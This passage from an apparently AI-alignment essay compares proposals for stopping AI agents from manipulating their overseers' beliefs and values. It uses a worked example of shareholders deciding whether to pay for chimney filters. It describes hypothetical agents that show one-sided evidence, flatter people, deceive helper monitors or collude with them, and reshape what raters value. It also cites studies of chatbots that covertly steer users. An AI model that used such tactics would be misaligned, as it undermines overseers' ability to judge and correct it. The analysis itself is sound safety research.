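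Transcripts cannot show that the assistant caused a change. A user who leaves a partner after the assistant calls the partner toxic may have already decided to leave. The study had no measure of what users valued before the conversation, no comparison group, and no way to link conversations by the same person. Experiments can address some of these limitations. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 adults filled in a values questionnaire at three points. A conversation with a chatbot introduced only as a thinking partner temporarily shifted their priorities towards personal concerns.

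Other observational work from 2026 concentrates on beliefs or on how people use chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied delusional spirals rather than typical use. It found flattery or undue agreement in more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages, and signs of delusion in more than 45 per cent of all messages. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) modelled how each side's false beliefs feed the other's. The chatbot's influence on the person was detectable for about nine of the person's messages, while the person's influence on the chatbot faded after about four of the chatbot's. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) followed 138,000 conversations over three years and recorded their topics, how far people treated the system as human, and who steered the conversation. None of the three papers sorts its findings into beliefs and values as Sharma and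 colleagues do.

Evidence on influence outside the laboratory is thin. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI systems have changed people's beliefs in many experiments, but that there is little systematic evidence that manipulation is widespread or especially effective in the real world. It suggests that manipulation may be harder there partly because reaching people costs money, mistakes have real consequences, and people hear competing views. The expense of reaching people and the presence of competing views offer little protection to shareholders who depend on the agent's own reports. The report also warns that training on human feedback may reward manipulation, and notes that researchers have little access to real conversations and few long-term studies.

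None of these observational studies follows people whose job is to rate an AI system's work for training. The users who press Claude's thumbs buttons come closest, but they choose which conversations to rate, and most are probably rating help with their own affairs. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment on work similar to rating, in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants corrected fewer of the system's mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI. Paid raters may be open to influence in the same way, but the experiment measured labelling errors, not participants' values.

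## Proposals that draw the line elsewhere

Researchers find it hard to sort real conversations into changed beliefs and changed values. Designers could avoid that task by protecting overseers with some other test. Five proposals attempt this while still letting overseers learn from the agent, and they differ in how they treat three messages the agent might send the shareholders:

- **A full emissions report.** The agent sends all its evidence, which justifies a belief in the harm of 0.8. The shareholders started at 0.2.
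- **One-sided facts.** The agent shows only the five studies, out of ten, that support the claim that the smoke does harm. Belief rises to 0.88, although all ten together would leave it at 0.5.
- **An open moral argument.** The agent says it wants the shareholders to care about people who will live near the factory a century from now. It gives its reasons and answers objections. It offers no new facts about the smoke, but W, the weight the shareholders give to the harm, rises.

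As before, filters cost 3 points and W starts at 5.

### Scoring by correct beliefs

Carroll and colleagues mention but don't develop the idea of evaluating everything an agent does as the person would if their beliefs were correct. Nobody is certain about the smoke, so suppose "correct" means the belief that all the available evidence supports, written B\*. Filters are then worth B\* × W − 3, whatever the shareholders currently believe.

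Suppose also that the factory fits filters only if the shareholders vote for them, and that leaving the chimneys alone scores 0. With the full report, B\* is 0.8 and filters score 1. An agent that stays silent loses the vote and scores 0, so it has a reason to report. With the ten balanced studies, B\* is 0.5 and filters score −0.5. An agent that won the vote by showing only five studies would score −0.5, whereas a path-specific score would give it 0.88 × 5 − 3 = 1.4.

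This method also avoids the recanting witness problem, in which belief has to count as changed on one path and unchanged on the other. If beliefs shape values, the designers can enter B\* on both paths, along with the W that the shareholders would have if they believed B\*. The designers still have to predict what people would value after learning the facts.

However, the score depends on the decision, not on how the agent obtained it. When filters really are worth having, the agent earns the same point whether it wins the vote with an honest report, a frightening lie or a moving film. The designers would need separate rules against the lie and the film.

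The designers would also have to know B\*, which is harder. Overseers need the agent because it knows things they don't, and if the designers rely on the agent to tell them B\*, it sets its own score. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can put people in a state where they would judge without mistakes, and one philosophical account they cite requires the ideal judge to be omniscient. B\* helps with the moral argument only if there are correct answers about what people owe to future generations, and the designers would need to know those answers too.

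### A new agent after every round of feedback

One proposed fix for reward tampering is to train a new agent from scratch after each round of feedback, so that no agent benefits from having influenced its raters. Anthropic did this with an early assistant. After each round, it updated its preference model and trained a new assistant against the updated model, but it did so to gather more data on high-scoring answers.

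This removes the reward for slow influence. If an agent spent a year making the shareholders easier to please, the designers would retire it before the shareholders' lower standards could raise its score.

But the ratings still reflect the old agent's influence. A preference model trained on the shareholders' ratings of the report with photographs will predict that photographs win approval, so the next agent will send photographs too, even though no agent was rewarded for its own influence.

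People who never saw the photographs could rate the plan instead, but someone would have to give them the evidence in another way. Retraining also doesn't help shareholders whose values an earlier agent changed, since they will express the new values in the next round.

The method does not restrict what a message contains. The agent may send the full report, the one-sided facts or the moral argument, and whichever gets the best immediate ratings will become more common.

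### A summary before the argument

People can often tell how an argument changes its readers' beliefs without reading it themselves. Someone who sees a friend's politics become extreme after the friend reads certain articles can decide not to read those articles, and seeing the change is unlikely to make their own politics extreme. If this holds generally, designers could train a second model to summarise the change of belief that each of the agent's messages is meant to produce. The shareholders would read the summary before deciding whether to read the message. This might roughly double the time oversight takes.

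*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea, with encouraging results. In the experiment, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice, and it secretly steered them towards a harmful aim, such as taking high-risk decisions with their money. After the chatbot's third reply, about half saw a notice warning that it could be manipulative. From then on, this group could see which replies used manipulative tactics and what hidden aims those tactics served. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's aim than those of people who saw no warnings.

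Every participant talked with a manipulative chatbot, though, so the experiment cannot show whether the warnings would have made people resist an honest one just as much. If so, the warnings would also keep overseers from learning what an honest agent could tell them.

The warnings were also more accurate than a real overseer could expect, because the researchers made the chatbot choose its tactic and aim before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that choice. They had first tried to detect tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, at 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance. A language model's agreement with them was only 0.01 to 0.11.

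Predicting how a conversation will change someone's beliefs is also difficult. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) measured 1,035 people's beliefs on a 100-point scale before and after they talked with a chatbot. Four language models then read the transcripts and predicted the changes. Their predictions correlated with the real changes at 0.38 to 0.46, well above chance. But the best model's root-mean-square error was 20 points, compared with about 22 for predicting the average change for everyone. Existing tools for detecting manipulation did worse, and only one of the scores tested was reliably related to how far people's beliefs moved.

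The agent may also try to deceive whoever writes the summaries. Ward and colleagues point out that an agent has an incentive to deceive a helper system that advises the overseer, and that the two systems might even cooperate to manipulate the overseer.

Even a perfect summary would give a message's conclusion without the grounds for it. "This message aims to raise your belief in the harm from 0.2 to 0.8" would fit both the full report and a fabricated one, and shareholders who don't want to pay for filters might refuse to read either. A useful summary of the one-sided facts would have to mention the five missing studies, and a summariser given only the message could not do this. The method suits the moral argument better, because shareholders can decide whether they want to hear a case for caring about future people, but they would make that decision using the values that the argument challenges.

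### Comparison with a world without the agent

Another approach is to measure how far people's preferences have moved from where they would have been without the agent. Ward and colleagues describe this as comparing two copies of the causal graph. In one, the agent acts as it did, and in the other, it does nothing or takes some safe default action. Kanwal and Tran turn the comparison into a limit on influence. They write θ for a person's preferences, π for the agent's policy and π₀ for the baseline policy, and define the divergence at time t as

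$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

where d is a measure of distance. The agent must keep the divergence below a maximum at every step and keep its sum over all steps within a budget.

Unlike a path-specific objective, this limit also counts influence that doesn't benefit the agent, such as when the film explaining lung damage made viewers care more.

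The formula has some odd consequences. The sum counts a change again at every step it lasts, so a lasting change of half a point uses up a budget of 5 in ten steps. Over a long enough period, a fixed budget rules out any lasting change, however small. The formula also compares averages, so an agent equally likely to raise or lower a shareholder's W by 4 points would appear to have no influence.

Like other impact measures, the limit gives the agent a reason to keep people's values at the baseline. Suppose the full report would lead the shareholders to care more about pollution. To stay within its limit, the agent could withhold the report. It could also send the report with a touching article about workers whose jobs depend on cheap production, so that W ended up unchanged. The agent would then be manipulating the shareholders to keep their values the same.

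The full report therefore passes easily only if the shareholders' values don't follow their beliefs and the designers leave derived preferences out of θ. Kanwal and Tran include practical goals in θ, so they would count a change of mind about filters as influence. The one-sided facts would pass whenever the full report did, but Kanwal and Tran have a separate rule for such cases. It requires that the expected error in beliefs that shape a person's preferences not grow, which would stop the agent from moving a shareholder from 0.5 to 0.88. They apply this rule only to factual errors, not to moral disagreement.

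The moral argument would use up some of the agent's budget no matter how openly the agent made it. Kanwal and Tran recognise that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable when people are already on a harmful course, such as addiction. They suggest comparing an educational system's effects with those of a human tutor. The shareholders' baseline could likewise be a human manager who sometimes raises moral questions, but the designers would then have to decide how persuasive that manager should be.

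### How the change came about

The researcher Nora Ammann judges a change in a person's values by how it happened, not by how large it is. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she argues that values can change legitimately or illegitimately, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

Ammann illustrates the difference with people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to jazz and going to concerts, and he could stop whenever he liked. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up with the same new value, so if only Elsa's change is objectionable, the reason must lie in the process. On Ammann's provisional account, a change is more legitimate the more the person directs it and the freer they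 remain to slow, stop or redirect it. Finley comes to love jazz through a stream of recommended videos. Finley didn't seek this out, and the recommender served its company's interests, but nobody coerced Finley. Ammann considers this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

Ammann looks at how values change because the result is hard to judge. A change may be bad by a person's old values and good by their new ones, and it is unclear which values to judge it by. Adapting an argument from John Stuart Mill, Ammann also argues against simply preventing all change, because people have often been wrong about what is valuable and should keep the ability to change their minds.

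Developers and researchers already write tests of this kind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes rational persuasion as having transparent goals and leaving people free to reflect, while manipulation deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. A list of values in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) permits influence only through evidence, demonstration and good argument, and prohibits nudging people towards a conclusion without disclosing it. By these standards, the full report and the moral argument are acceptable, but the one-sided facts are not, because the agent concealed both its aim and the opposing evidence.

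Such standards are hard to apply consistently. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers disagree about how to separate manipulation from legitimate influence. Asking whether people directed the change in their own values doesn't settle every case. People who join a new circle of friends often take on its values without much reflection, and few would call this illegitimate. A patient may freely choose a drug without foreseeing how it will change them.

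An agent trained to satisfy a judge of the process would also learn to produce whatever signs the judge looks for. The chatbot that Teng and colleagues used to shift moral judgements mostly asked questions, which looks much like helping someone think. The clearest objection to the chatbot is that it concealed its aim, which a judge who read only the conversation could easily miss. Such a judge would be hard to test too, since Sharma and colleagues had no real case of distorted values to test theirs on.

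### How the tests compare

The table adds the original rule, in the form of a path-specific score.

| Test | Full report | One-sided facts | Open moral argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | Credited, but less or not at all if values follow beliefs | Credited | Not credited |
| Correct beliefs | Credited if it wins a vote that informed shareholders would support | Penalised if it wins a vote they would oppose | Not credited, unless moral claims can be correct |
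| New agent each round | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Summary first | Shareholders choose | Shareholders choose, probably without knowing what is missing | Shareholders choose |
| Comparison with no agent | Allowed if values stay the same | Allowed, unless designers add a rule against factual error | Counts against the limit |
| Process of change | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |

Only the process test clearly gives the result most people would want for all three messages, but it also depends more than the other tests on someone's judgement of each conversation.

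### Replacing the rule or keeping it as a guide

The first reasons to replace the original rule are its two failures in the table. The rule rewards the one-sided facts, and it gives little or no credit for the full report if the overseers' values closely follow their beliefs.

Another argument is that people should be able to outgrow their values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that anchoring people to their current values may keep them from experiences that often change values. It cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who holds that someone whose values change over time should choose by a weighted combination of their past, present and future values. If designers simply put this combination into the agent's score, the agent would again gain by changing what people want. For example, if future values counted for half and the agent could raise a shareholder's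 future W from 5 to 10, the combined weight would rise from 5 to 7.5.

Ammann, drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, also worries about writing values down at all. Once people express a value as a number, they tend to notice what the number measures and neglect the rest, as when schools that concentrate on grades lose sight of curiosity. Similarly, shareholders who saw their agent serve a recorded W efficiently for years might stop asking what else they cared about.

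The original rule, however, is less restrictive than it looks. It allows the agent to make moral arguments, and the shareholders can ask for one or hear one from somebody else. The rule only ensures that the agent has no stake in whether the argument succeeds. It also doesn't require anyone to judge which changes of value are good or which conversations were legitimate, judgements that an agent under training could learn to exploit.

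Mistakes about values may also be harder to correct than mistakes about facts. If the agent shows the shareholders only five of ten studies, anyone can later show them the other five, and they will usually still want to know the truth. But shareholders whose values have changed may see nothing to correct. If so, not rewarding the agent for some good changes of value does less harm than rewarding it for bad ones. This argument is strongest for films, photographs and flattery, which the designers can separate from the evidence, and weakest when the evidence itself changes values.

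The original rule and the process test are compatible, because the rule determines what the agent gets credit for and the test determines what it may do. Designers could require the agent to disclose its aims and include opposing evidence, and still give it no credit for approval that comes through changed values. The agent could then argue on behalf of future people without gaining if it succeeded, but it could not send the five studies without the opposing evidence. Someone would still have to check what the agent had left out. The agent would also have too little reason to inform shareholders who start to care about the harm as soon as they believe it is real.
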